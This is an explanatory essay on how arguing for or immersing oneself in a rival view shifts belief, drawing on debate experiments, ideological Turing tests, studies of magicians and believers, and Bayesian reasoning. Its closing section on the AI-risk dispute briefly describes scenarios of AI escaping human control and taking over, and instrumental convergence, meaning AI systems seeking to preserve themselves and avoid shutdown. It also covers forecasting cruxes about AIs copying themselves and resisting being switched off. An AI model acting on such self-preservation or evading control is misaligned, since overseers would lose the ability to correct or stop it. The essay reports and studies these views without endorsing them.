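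In one debate, the motion was to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement. Debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. A figure above 35% would help the side supporting the motion. Accurate estimates improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

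Across all the motions, debaters on the supporting side put the probability of facts that helped their case, like this one, 7 percentage points higher than their opponents did. They also put the supporting side's chance of winning most of the debates in other rooms 6 points higher than their opponents did, although their skill could not affect those results. The judges' estimates of the facts suggest that each side had moved about equally, so a typical debater had shifted by about half the gap, or three or four points.

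An hour of debate did not clearly narrow either gap, although debaters could name more arguments for the other side afterwards. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the shift in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect, which suggests that debaters believed their answers and weren't just supporting their team. More experienced debaters shifted about half as much on the facts, but their confidence in their side rose as much as other debaters' did.

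Biased search explains part of this. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. A statistical analysis attributed 44% of the shift in confidence to this imbalance, but only 14% of the shift in factual beliefs.

The effects were about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory experiments, but still larger than the effect of politics on the same factual questions. Before a debate, debaters whose politics matched the motion rated helpful facts 4.6 points more likely than other debaters did. The difference shrank to 1.4 points afterwards, perhaps because many debaters had just argued against their own politics.

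Self-persuasion moves people towards whichever side they argue. If Ana keeps giving speeches in favour of the dam, she may come to support it more strongly without learning anything new about the river.

### Pretending in front of judges

Competition debaters have to be persuasive, but they don't have to pass as people who hold the view they argue for. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck added that requirement in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025, revised December 2026). They recruited 203 students at an American university who had clear opinions on issues such as abortion, affirmative action and mask rules, and randomly assigned half to argue for their own side and half for the other.

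Some students wrote an essay and the rest debated in an anonymous online chat. Everyone had 25 minutes to prepare, and the debates lasted another 25. The researchers paired debaters who agreed with each other, so a student defending her own view faced an opponent who secretly shared it. At least three other participants then judged each essay or debate. Students could earn up to $24, or the equivalent in course credit, if most judges found them both persuasive and sincere.

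The students rated their agreement with a policy on a five-point scale before the session, immediately after it, and typically about two weeks later. A positive number in the table means movement towards the opposite view or towards neutrality. The follow-up figures for students who argued their own side are approximate, because they come from subtracting one published estimate from another.

| Task | Students | Shift straight afterwards | Shift at follow-up |
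|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote for the other side | 25 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Debated for the other side | 75 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Wrote for their own side | 25 | 0.12 | about −0.1 |
| Debated for their own side | 78 | 0.18 | about 0.3 |

A shift of 0.91 is nearly one step on the scale, which would take a student from "strongly agree" to "agree", or from "agree" to roughly neutral. Students therefore typically moderated their views rather than switching sides.

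Students who debated for their own side also moved a little, possibly because they had to listen to the opposing case. By the follow-up, the difference between the two groups of debaters was small enough to be due to chance. The difference was still clear among the writers, though only 27 of the 50 answered the last survey.

Gamba and colleagues also measured animosity by how warmly students felt towards people who agreed and disagreed with them on the issue. Immediately after the session, about 60% of those who had written for the other side felt warmer towards the group they liked less, as did about 45% of those who had debated for it. At follow-up, the figures were 38% for the writers and about 50% for the debaters, and only the debaters' average improvement was still statistically detectable. Gamba and colleagues suggest that defending a view against live replies makes the change in feelings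 last.

The evidence for this difference between writing and debating is weak. Only 13 of the students who wrote for the other side answered the follow-up survey, and the experiment was too small to show that the formats differ in their effect on animosity. The researchers also did not randomly assign students to a format. They ran the debates in the 2023–24 academic year and the writing sessions in autumn 2024, shortly after a presidential election. About 60% of the students were liberal and 10% conservative, so the results may not apply to a more evenly divided group.

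### Convincing imitators did not change more

If people change their minds because they have learned to think like the other side, those who imitate it best should change most. The judges' votes are the most direct evidence on this, and Gamba and colleagues found no reliable sign of it. Compared with other students doing the same task, those the judges picked as authentic moved 0.21 points less right after the session and 0.31 points more at follow-up, but both differences could be due to chance. Students picked for the best argument did not reliably change more either, and being picked for either reason did not predict a greater fall in animosity.

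So a person may persuade herself with a poor imitation of the other side's arguments. Ana's speech against the dam might raise her own estimate of the risk even if Ben would not recognize any of its arguments as his own.

But the experiment can't rule out a link between fluency and change. Before correction for multiple tests, the follow-up estimate for authentic students is compatible with an extra shift of 0.02 to 0.60 points, and the upper end is about as large as the immediate effect of debating for the other side. The estimates also combine students who argued for the other side with students who argued for their own, who could sound sincere without being fluent in the opposing view.

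The researchers used other participants as judges and did not select them for holding the view in question. Like the social scientists who marked Collins's answers on gravitational waves, these judges may have missed mistakes that an insider would notice.

### When imagining the opponent gets in the way

The experiments in *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* seem to show the opposite, because people who imagined an opponent while producing his arguments became less open to them. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* (2019) describes two of these experiments. In one, 484 Reddit users were led to expect a debate about universal health care with a fictitious 22-year-old man from Ohio with the opposite political ideology. To prepare, some users listed reasons why someone might disagree with them. The others first pictured the man's life and feelings, then listed reasons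 why he might hold his position.

Users who only listed reasons for the other side moved 1.52 points towards it on a 100-point scale, while those who also imagined an opponent moved 0.39. In an experiment on universal basic income with 1,200 other people, the shifts were 5.51 and 1.72 points. Imagining an opponent therefore removed most of the effect of arguing the other side, but did not make the average participant more extreme.

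The participants do not seem to have sabotaged the task. Rhia Catapano, who led the research, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* that they wrote arguments the other side might really use. The problem was that these arguments appealed to the other side's values. In the health-care experiment, participants rated on a seven-point scale how well their arguments fitted their own values. The average was 3.53 for those who only listed reasons and 3.27 for those who also imagined the opponent.

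That difference looks too small to explain such a large drop in persuasion. The basic-income experiment supports the explanation better because it varied whom participants imagined. Some pictured someone who disagreed with them about basic income but shared their general political ideology. According to Kellogg Insight, this group changed even more than people who listed arguments without imagining anyone. The researchers are unsure why, but one possibility is that people dislike disagreeing with their own political group.

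### How both results could be true

Gamba and colleagues compared people who argued for the other side with people who argued for their own, whereas Catapano and her colleagues compared two ways of arguing for the other side. In both sets of experiments, people who argued against their own view moved towards the opposite one on average. Gamba and colleagues call their task perspective-taking, but they did not ask students to picture the life of a particular opponent.

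Their students could therefore choose arguments that suited their own values, as long as the judges believed them. For example, a liberal student arguing against affirmative action might say that it does too little for poor families. That argument may sound sincere to other students and also appeal to the writer, even if most opponents of the policy care more about applying the same rules to every applicant. Such arguments would explain how students persuaded themselves without becoming fluent in the other side's view.

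Rewarding authenticity should work against this, since the safest way to sound like an opponent is to use the opponent's reasons. If the clash of values matters, the students judged most authentic should have changed least. They changed slightly less right after the session, but the difference was not reliable and reversed at follow-up. The judges' votes therefore neither confirm nor refute Catapano's explanation.

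The time people spent on the task may matter too. Gamba's students prepared for 25 minutes and then wrote or debated. At first, those who debated for the other side moved about 15% of the length of the scale, compared with 1.5% and 5.5% for people who only listed reasons in Catapano's experiments. The topics, participants and scales also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to effort.

Suppose Ana prepares her speech by imagining another hydrologist who opposes the dam. She will probably think of arguments about gaps in the fish counts, which may be good by her own standards. If she imagines Ben instead, she will have to rely on what the older fishermen remember, and Catapano's results suggest that her own view would then change less. But the Reddit users had only just begun to imagine a man they would never meet. After a season on the river, Ana might find the fishermen's memories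 more persuasive than she does now.

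## When immersion changes belief without good reason

If Ana returns from the river with more trust in the fishermen's memories, she may have learned how reliable those memories are. Or she may have picked up the families' way of judging as people pick up an accent, in which case she would trust the memories even if they were worthless. The two changes could feel the same to her.

### How Londoners came to accept magic

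In the early 1980s the American anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied Londoners who called themselves magicians. According to a review in International Times, she spent almost every night of fourteen months with them. She told them about her research, though they tended to forget it. One group included teachers, librarians, a nurse, an electrician and a lawyer, according to the New York Review of Books, which also notes that a rather high proportion of the magicians worked with computers. Luhrmann's book *Persuasions of the Witch's Craft* (1989) explains how educated, middle-class people who had once been sceptical became committed to magic.

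The magicians believed that mind and matter are essentially one, so a well-directed surge of mental energy can change events. To them, a spell was a wish sent out with such energy. Luhrmann found that feelings and experiences did the most to convince people of these ideas. She used the term "interpretive drift" for the slow change in how they interpreted events.

The drift begins with what people notice. A newcomer who studies astrology, the tarot and magical symbols starts to see connections where he used to see coincidence. Suppose his group holds a ritual involving water, and a pipe bursts in his kitchen that week. He now thinks the two events are connected.

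Immersion then brings new experiences. In *magic* (2011), Luhrmann describes the visualisation exercises she practised for thirty minutes a day for nine months. In one, she looked round her room, closed her eyes, rebuilt the room in her imagination and looked again to check it. Others took her on imaginary walks or journeys to an ideal room. After about a year, her mental images seemed sharper and more solid. One morning, after reading late into the night about Arthurian Britain, she woke and saw six druids standing against her window. They beckoned to her, but they had gone by the time she was out of bed. Other magicians told her of similar moments, when they had seen the Goddess or a flash of light.

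Finally, people find justifications. The magicians remembered successful spells and forgot the rest. They also defined success loosely, so either a burst pipe or floods of tears could fulfil a ritual about water, and a fertility spell for Mary might take effect on Joan, who was standing next to her. Some magicians argued that everything was relative. Like the Azande, the magicians could admit that a ritual had failed without doubting the whole system.

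Luhrmann changed in some of these ways. The American Conservative's *Do Ideas Create Realities?* quotes her as saying that she was "hooked" and that the "pertinence" of tarot cards astonished her. Yet she also wrote, "I never have and do not now 'believe' in magic", and she did not think the druids had been there in the flesh. So a person can come to notice and experience what believers do without sharing their belief. But she had reasons besides evidence for not believing, and admitted, "I stood to lose credibility and career by adherence". The risk to her career, like the excitement of a candlelit ritual, is not evidence about whether magic works.

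The magicians had chosen magic, so perhaps it attracted people prone to visions. Luhrmann's later research on American evangelical Christians makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Newcomers to the churches she studied would say that God did not talk to them, but some months later they sometimes reported recognising his voice. Her *On Anthropological Findings* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than a hundred people to practise prayer or to hear lectures on the gospels. Those who practised prayer reported more vivid mental images and more unusual sensory experiences, and they felt God's presence more. Because the assignment was random, the difference is good evidence that practice changes experience, though it does not show whether God was present.

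### Pascal's advice

Evans-Pritchard came to half believe in witchcraft after running his household by the poison oracle, though he had not set out to. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, recommended using practice to produce belief deliberately. In his *Pensées*, he argues that people should bet on God's existence because they stand to gain eternal happiness and have little to lose. He imagines a reader who accepts this argument but still cannot believe, and tells him to act as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, and belief will come naturally. The reader replies that this is what he fears, and Pascal asks him what he has to lose.

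The advice may well work, but it would presumably work for other religions too. If a routine produces belief in most people who keep it up, their belief is no sign that the religion is true. Pascal could accept this because he was giving his reader a practical reason to acquire a belief and did not offer the holy water as evidence. A person who studies a rival framework to find out who is right wants to end up believing it only if it is true, so she needs more than a routine that produces belief.

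### How much being persuaded should count

Being persuaded is evidence for a view only if it is more likely to happen when the view is true than when it is false. Suppose a learner gives a rival view a 5% chance of being true, and immersion would persuade 60% of people like her if it were. She also needs to know how many it would persuade if the view were false. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, then gives:

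new odds = old odds × (share persuaded if true / share persuaded if false)

A person who gives a view a 5% probability puts its odds at 1 to 19. If immersion persuades 60% of people whether the view is true or false, being persuaded should not change those odds. If it persuades 60% when the view is true and 40% when it is false, being persuaded should multiply the odds by 60/40, or 1.5. The odds become 1.5 to 19, which is a probability of about 7.3%.

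If there were 1,000 such views and 50 were true, immersion in the second case would persuade her of 30 true views and 380 false ones. Only 30 of the 410 views she came to hold would be true. The table shows how this result depends on the share of false views she is persuaded of.

| Persuaded if true | Persuaded if false | Her probability if persuaded | Her probability if not persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
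| 60% | 60% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 40% | 7.3% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 3% | 51% | 2.1% |

A convert usually feels much surer than 7.3%. In this example, conversion would justify even odds only if immersion persuaded as few as about 3% of people when the view is false.

People rarely know these percentages, but they can get some idea of them by looking at groups that contradict each other. Suppose five groups hold incompatible views and each wins over 60% of the people who live among its members. At most one group can be right, so at least four are persuading 60% of those people of something false. Luhrmann's two studies suggest a similar comparison. Londoners who practised visualisation sometimes saw the Goddess, and Americans who practised prayer sometimes heard God. A sceptic would expect these results, but so would an evangelical who believes that God speaks to those who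 learn to listen, so the results don't favour either view.

The calculation assumes that the learner has no other evidence. If Ana also counted young fish in the side channels, she should treat the count as separate evidence, even though she was with the fishermen when she made it.

### Arguments for staying out

Even a book can persuade a reader of something false. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory *Ages in Chaos*. It seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. It finally helped to read other authors of the same kind, whose theories contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit, yet each seemed to have practically proved his case. Alexander concluded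 that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to trust professional archaeologists.

He calls this attitude epistemic learned helplessness. If false arguments seem as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing gives him no evidence that it is right, and he should keep his earlier opinion, as in the first row of the table. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but he thinks nearly everyone would usually do better not to adopt a conclusion just because the argument for it seems sound. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, because many of them turn out to be wrong.

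Jeremy Fantl's *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) defends a similar policy on philosophical grounds. Fantl argues that a person can still know something after spending a long time with an argument against it, finding the argument compelling and seeing no flaw in it. According to The Philosophical Quarterly's review, he thinks people may refuse to engage with arguments they know to be misleading. For example, a historian who knows that the Holocaust happened can infer that a clever argument that it didn't contains a mistake, even if she can't find it.

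Fantl thinks she should not engage with such an argument open-mindedly, because he takes that to mean being willing to change her mind, and she could lose something she knows. He also thinks she should rarely engage closed-mindedly. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, replies that closed-minded engagement can be fruitful and need not involve deception. Fantl answers in his *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* that it can be difficult to help people change their minds while presenting oneself as taking an "objective stance" towards them.

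Another dispute is whether amateurs can more easily dismiss a relevant counterargument and keep their knowledge. An expert who can't find a flaw in an argument has some reason to think there is none, but an amateur might easily miss one, so her failure to find it seems less of a threat to what she knows. Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, questions whether amateurs have this advantage. If they do, a learner loses some of it as she becomes fluent in the rival framework.

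Fantl's argument applies to fewer cases than Alexander's, because it covers only what people know. It may apply to the scientist who studies a vaccine-sceptic, since she can know that a vaccine does not cause autism. Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that the dam will ruin the fishery, so she can't claim to know that every argument for Ben's view is misleading, and Fantl's argument doesn't apply to her.

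### Debunking a belief by its origin

If Ana does change her mind, a colleague may tell her that she only thinks so because she spent a season with the fishermen. In a debunking argument like this one, the critic claims that whatever caused a belief would have caused it whether or not it was true, so the person should give it up. The philosopher Roger White examined such challenges in a 2010 paper and doubted that a belief's origin adds much to more familiar reasons to question it, such as finding that equally capable people disagree. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova argues that evidence of an irrelevant influence undermines a belief only in some cases.

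Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, gives a rule for telling these cases apart. He imagines a scholar who tosses a coin to choose between Oxford and Harvard. The scholar goes to Oxford, where he comes to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. He then learns that he would have rejected the distinction at Harvard, even with the same evidence. Schechter, in a reply to Elga, explains that one might expect the scholar to become less confident because his belief does not come solely from the evidence.

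For Elga, whether the scholar should become less sure of his belief depends on how Oxford influenced him. Suppose both universities teach the same standards of reasoning, but students are too ready to accept what the local experts say. Then the scholar has probably broken his own standards and should become less sure. Elga compares him to a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii and then notices that her altitude puts her at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair her reasoning without her noticing. She should distrust the calculation even if she did it perfectly.

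Now suppose that the two universities teach different standards and that students apply them without error. Elga says that the scholar then has no special reason for doubt and may think himself lucky that the coin sent him to Oxford. One might object that he had at least an even chance of ending up with the wrong standards. Elga replies that nobody can independently confirm that their own standards are right, so the coin only makes a general sceptical problem more vivid.

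Interpretive drift can involve both kinds of influence. A magician who forgets failed spells is like the pilot if he would agree, on reflection, that failures count as evidence. A magician who now thinks that all truth is relative has changed his standards, and Elga's rule gives him no special reason to worry.

This is uncomfortable for anyone about to immerse herself in a framework, because the more it changes her standards, the less reason she will have to doubt the result. It also seems to conflict with the table, in which the learner treats her conversion like a reading from an instrument that may be faulty. Elga thinks people can treat their eyesight this way, as they do when they wear tinted glasses, but he denies that they must always treat their considered judgments this way. If they had to, he argues, no reasonable person could ever learn that chance had shaped how she judges, which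 is absurd. But before immersion, a learner still has her old standards. She can use them to foresee that she might be persuaded of something false, and to decide in advance how much being persuaded should count.

### What staying out costs

Refusing immersion preserves false beliefs as well as true ones. Alexander notes that people who grow up in certain circles find it "weird" to hear that astrology doesn't work, so their caution keeps them believing in it. He also concedes that only people without learned helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong, though they are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky.

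Trusting experts is not always safer. A law student who commented on the Slate Star Codex essay while researching eugenics had found that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. He gave no reasons, so nobody can tell whether he had found a flaw in the arguments or had just refused to be moved by them. Someone already convinced that compulsory sterilisation was wrong would have been right, and might well have been led into error by deferring to prestigious scientists, as Alexander does about archaeology.

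A person's upbringing was also an immersion, and usually a longer one than any she undertakes later. Elga mentions Fred, whose political views depend on where his parents settled, which they decided by coin toss. If origins count against the beliefs Ana acquires on the river, they also count against those she acquired while training as a hydrologist. This is a good reply to anyone who treats her starting 5% as neutral, because the calculation only revises a probability she already has. But immersions aren't all equally trustworthy. Ana's training included predictions about river flow that could have failed, so she has better grounds for trusting what it taught her about flow than what it taught her about fishermen's memories.

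Some evidence is also visible only to people with training. A medical student looking at her first chest X-rays may see only ribs and shadows, but months later she sees a tumour. We'd be silly to dismiss what she sees because an untrained person can't see it. Suppose that, once trained, she reports a tumour in 80% of the X-rays that show one and in 10% of those that don't. If 5% of patients have a tumour, her report raises the probability that a patient has one from 5% to about 30%.

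Luhrmann's training also changed what she saw. The medical student can compare her readings with biopsies, which show how often she sees tumours that are not there. Luhrmann could check the exercise about her room by opening her eyes, but she had nothing to check the imaginary walks or the druids against. Immersion therefore deserves more trust when learners regularly find out whether they were right.

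### Safeguards

Before her season begins, Ana can write down her 10% estimate that the dam will ruin the fishery, her reasons, and how likely she thinks the families would be to win her over even if the dam were harmless. Suppose she comes home at 30%. To justify that change, what happened on the river must be nearly four times as likely if the dam will ruin the fishery as if it won't. She can then look through her notes for evidence that strong. A run of thin fish that she measured herself might qualify, but the families' kindness would not. Keeping such a record is a proposal, and the best argument for it is that the magicians forgot their failures. If they had written down each spell and its intended result in advance, they would have found it harder to count a burst pipe as a success.

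She could also immerse herself in both views. This too is a proposal, though Alexander's reading of rival pseudohistorians is an informal example. It taught him how easily he could be convinced, rather than which author was right. The competition debaters did not clearly move closer together after hearing the other side, but listening during a contest is very different from immersing oneself in each side in turn. The order might also matter, if people tend to favour the view they studied last.

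Researchers have tested how much of a change in belief lasts after a brief exposure ends. Students who argued for the other side kept most of their shift for about two weeks, whereas most of the Fox viewers eventually lost theirs. These results don't show whether the lasting changes were justified. The Fox viewers may have lost accurate information along with any undue influence. They had also returned to watching Fox. Ana would likewise return to an office full of hydrologists, so she would spend her time away from one framework in another.

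Outside checks do not depend on the learner's own sense of having judged well. Researchers have used them to test understanding, as in the Imitation Game and the experiment on couples. It is harder to check whether a new belief is true. Ana could ask a colleague who stayed at home to assess her reasons, without telling him her new estimate. The weakness of this proposal is that he might reject something she has only just learned to see.

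Where the two frameworks predict different things, Ana can test them without relying on either side's judgment. Suppose the older fishermen expect the fish in a certain side channel to be thin by autumn, and her models imply they will be healthy. In spring, she can write down both predictions and the weight below which a fish of a given length counts as thin. Someone who has never met her or Ben can then weigh the fish in autumn.

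## What mutual understanding has done in the AI-risk dispute

Some people who disagree about whether artificial intelligence will cause human extinction have spent months trying to understand each other. They have no quick test like Ana and Ben's, who can settle part of their dispute by weighing fish in the autumn. But both sides are alive and can correct misunderstandings, which Kuhn's Aristotelians could not do, and researchers have recorded what some participants believed before and after these attempts.

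### A successor or a technology

On one view, AI may become a successor to humanity and escape human control. Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors described how this might happen in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) summarises it as a scenario in which, within two years, AI agents outperform people at virtually every task and the United States and China enter an arms race.

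The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* puts the start of this loop two to ten years away. AI companies could then use the resulting superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, such as slow bureaucracies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are more pessimistic. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that companies grow AI systems rather than build them. Engineers know what each part of a television does, but nobody understands how the numbers inside a language model solve a problem, so nobody can reliably steer such a system towards human values. They argue that a superintelligence with other aims would kill everyone. Soares puts the chance above 95%.

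Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, set out the rival view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal. But a new method affects society only after companies turn it into products, people adopt them, and organisations rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too. Since its benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, they see many opportunities to keep it under control.

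In *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel compares the two views of AI risk to the drawing that looks like a duck one moment and a rabbit the next. She is trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to weigh an argument against its counterargument. But she found each side's case compelling while she was reading it, and could hardly hold both in mind at once. She concluded that she was comparing two worldviews, each made up of assumptions, methods, predictions and values that support one another, and that a reader has to take a worldview apart to judge it.

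Samuel's experience resembles that of Kuhn's bilingual, who has to switch between two theories because she cannot apply both at once. But someone can find a view compelling while reading its defenders and still be unable to reason within it. The comparison with the duck-rabbit drawing is also imperfect, because the two views of AI predict different futures, while no further evidence could show that the drawing is really a duck.

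### Do they mean the same things by their words?

Of the disputed words, "intelligence" is the most likely to mean different things to the two sides. The AI Futures Project treats it as something a mind can have more or less of. Its writers grant that nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but they say Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and they think AI could surpass people just as clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can rank species on one scale of intelligence. They prefer to ask about power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have increased by making tools. They count what a trained team can do with its tools as human ability.

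Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there was no reason for evolution on the African savanna to have perfected human forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected the idea that biology fixes human ability. In a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that they read his reply several times and still could not tell where they disagreed with him.

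However, the two sides don't need a new language to discuss their difficulty. Anyone can ask in ordinary English whether an AI working alone would beat a team of trained forecasters using simple software, and both sides would understand the question and could bet on the answer.

The two sides seem to differ more in the beliefs they attach to "goal" and "control" than in what they mean by the words. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of opinion. One cluster regards AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. The other expects advanced AI to behave like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. This expectation does not depend on AI having feelings, because a system pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off. "Instrumental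 convergence" is AI researchers' term for this tendency of systems with different goals to share certain sub-goals. People who doubt that it will happen can still describe what it would look like.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can restrain AI systems without first solving alignment, the problem of making those systems pursue what people want. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects restraints other than alignment to fail once AI is far more capable than people. Both sides mean much the same thing by restraining a system, but they disagree about how long it will work.

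The terms "tool" and "agent" are closer to Kuhn's example of planets. If people expect tools to stay under control and agents to pursue their own ends, then under his no-overlap principle an AI system can't be both. But these expectations conflict only where the system's own ends might defeat its user's, and the two sides can discuss that possibility directly.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk. They separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved. On average, 40.1% of the root disagreements concerned what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were factual and 11.1% concerned values. The remaining 4% or so concerned definitions.

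Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a catastrophic failure.

The 4% figure is probably too low, because the method looks for incompatible claims about the same proposition. If two speakers use "intelligence" differently, they may not be discussing the same proposition, and the software could miss the difference or misclassify it as a disagreement about causes. Speakers also left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated. Still, the method can detect at least some disputes of this kind, since it found that definitions and values mattered more in arguments about AI companionship.

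### Eight weeks of talking

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, discussed threats to humanity. The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never absorbed the arguments for concern, while others suspected that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics.

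The institute tested these suspicions in April and May 2023, in a study published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament, and eleven concerned participants whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The researchers chose people on both sides who seemed able to explain their views and willing to collaborate.

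Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended question sessions with AI-risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The project was therefore a better test of what happens when skeptics study the case for concern than of the reverse.

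The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which the population stayed below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
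| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the concerned and skeptical groups' medians narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20. The median concerned participant's odds were about 330 times the median skeptic's at the start and about 210 times at the end. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell, so they did not clearly move in either direction.

Little of even this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, which they could have learned from news coverage. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were beginning to respond. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without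 causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

At most a few people reported changing their minds because of an argument. The study had no comparison group who made forecasts eight weeks apart without talking to anyone, so only the participants' own accounts can separate the effect of the conversations from that of the news, and people can be wrong about why they changed their minds. The researchers had also selected people who strongly disagreed, and someone with no settled view might have moved further. A version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), with a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

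### How well the two groups understood each other

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants listed the skeptics' arguments as follows: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The skeptics had given all of these themselves. They also knew that the other side worried about fast progress, unsolved alignment, instrumental convergence and companies rushing.

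One skeptic, whom the report calls Blake, even captured the other side's tone. Blake wrote, as they might, that "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", the skeptics had given no convincing reason to ignore instrumental convergence.

The summaries did not match everywhere. Skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that one of the best arguments for concern was precaution, the idea that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 25% hardly needs this argument. The concerned participants argued instead that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, a point the skeptics' summaries largely left out. The skeptics may therefore have given reasons that would persuade someone who shared their low estimate of the risk, as a steelmanner does.

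Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how well participants' summaries matched the other side's arguments, without running a blind ideological Turing test. Participants had been hearing those arguments for weeks, so a good memory could have been enough to summarize them. In general comments, some participants said the other side still misunderstood them. The researchers allow that there may be a deeper level of understanding that takes longer to reach.

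The study could fairly easily have tested which participants could make new judgments within the rival view. Participants gave forecasts on 33 possible cruxes, including how each would change their estimate of catastrophe, and each group could first have predicted the other's answers. Some people in the wider dispute do practise imitating the other side. Liron Shapira, who warns that AI may cause extinction, has practised an ideological Turing test as the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks this much less likely. Only people who share Hanson's view could judge whether such an imitation succeeds.

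### What would change their minds

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would worry more if this happened, because they trusted demonstrations more than theory. Concerned participants would worry less if several more years of progress passed without such a finding.

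Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap for a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Part of the reason is arithmetical. A person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it would lower her estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise her estimate to 29.7%:

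0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The same rule limits a skeptic who starts at 0.1%. He can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of his estimate ever rising above 1%, because the average of his possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. His failure to move much in eight weeks is therefore poor evidence that he was stubborn or had misunderstood.

The two groups also wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. News that settled one group's doubts would often leave the other unmoved. The groups could also interpret the same result differently. If told that an AI had resisted being shut down, a concerned participant might picture it defying a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture a harmless incident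 that technically met the definition.

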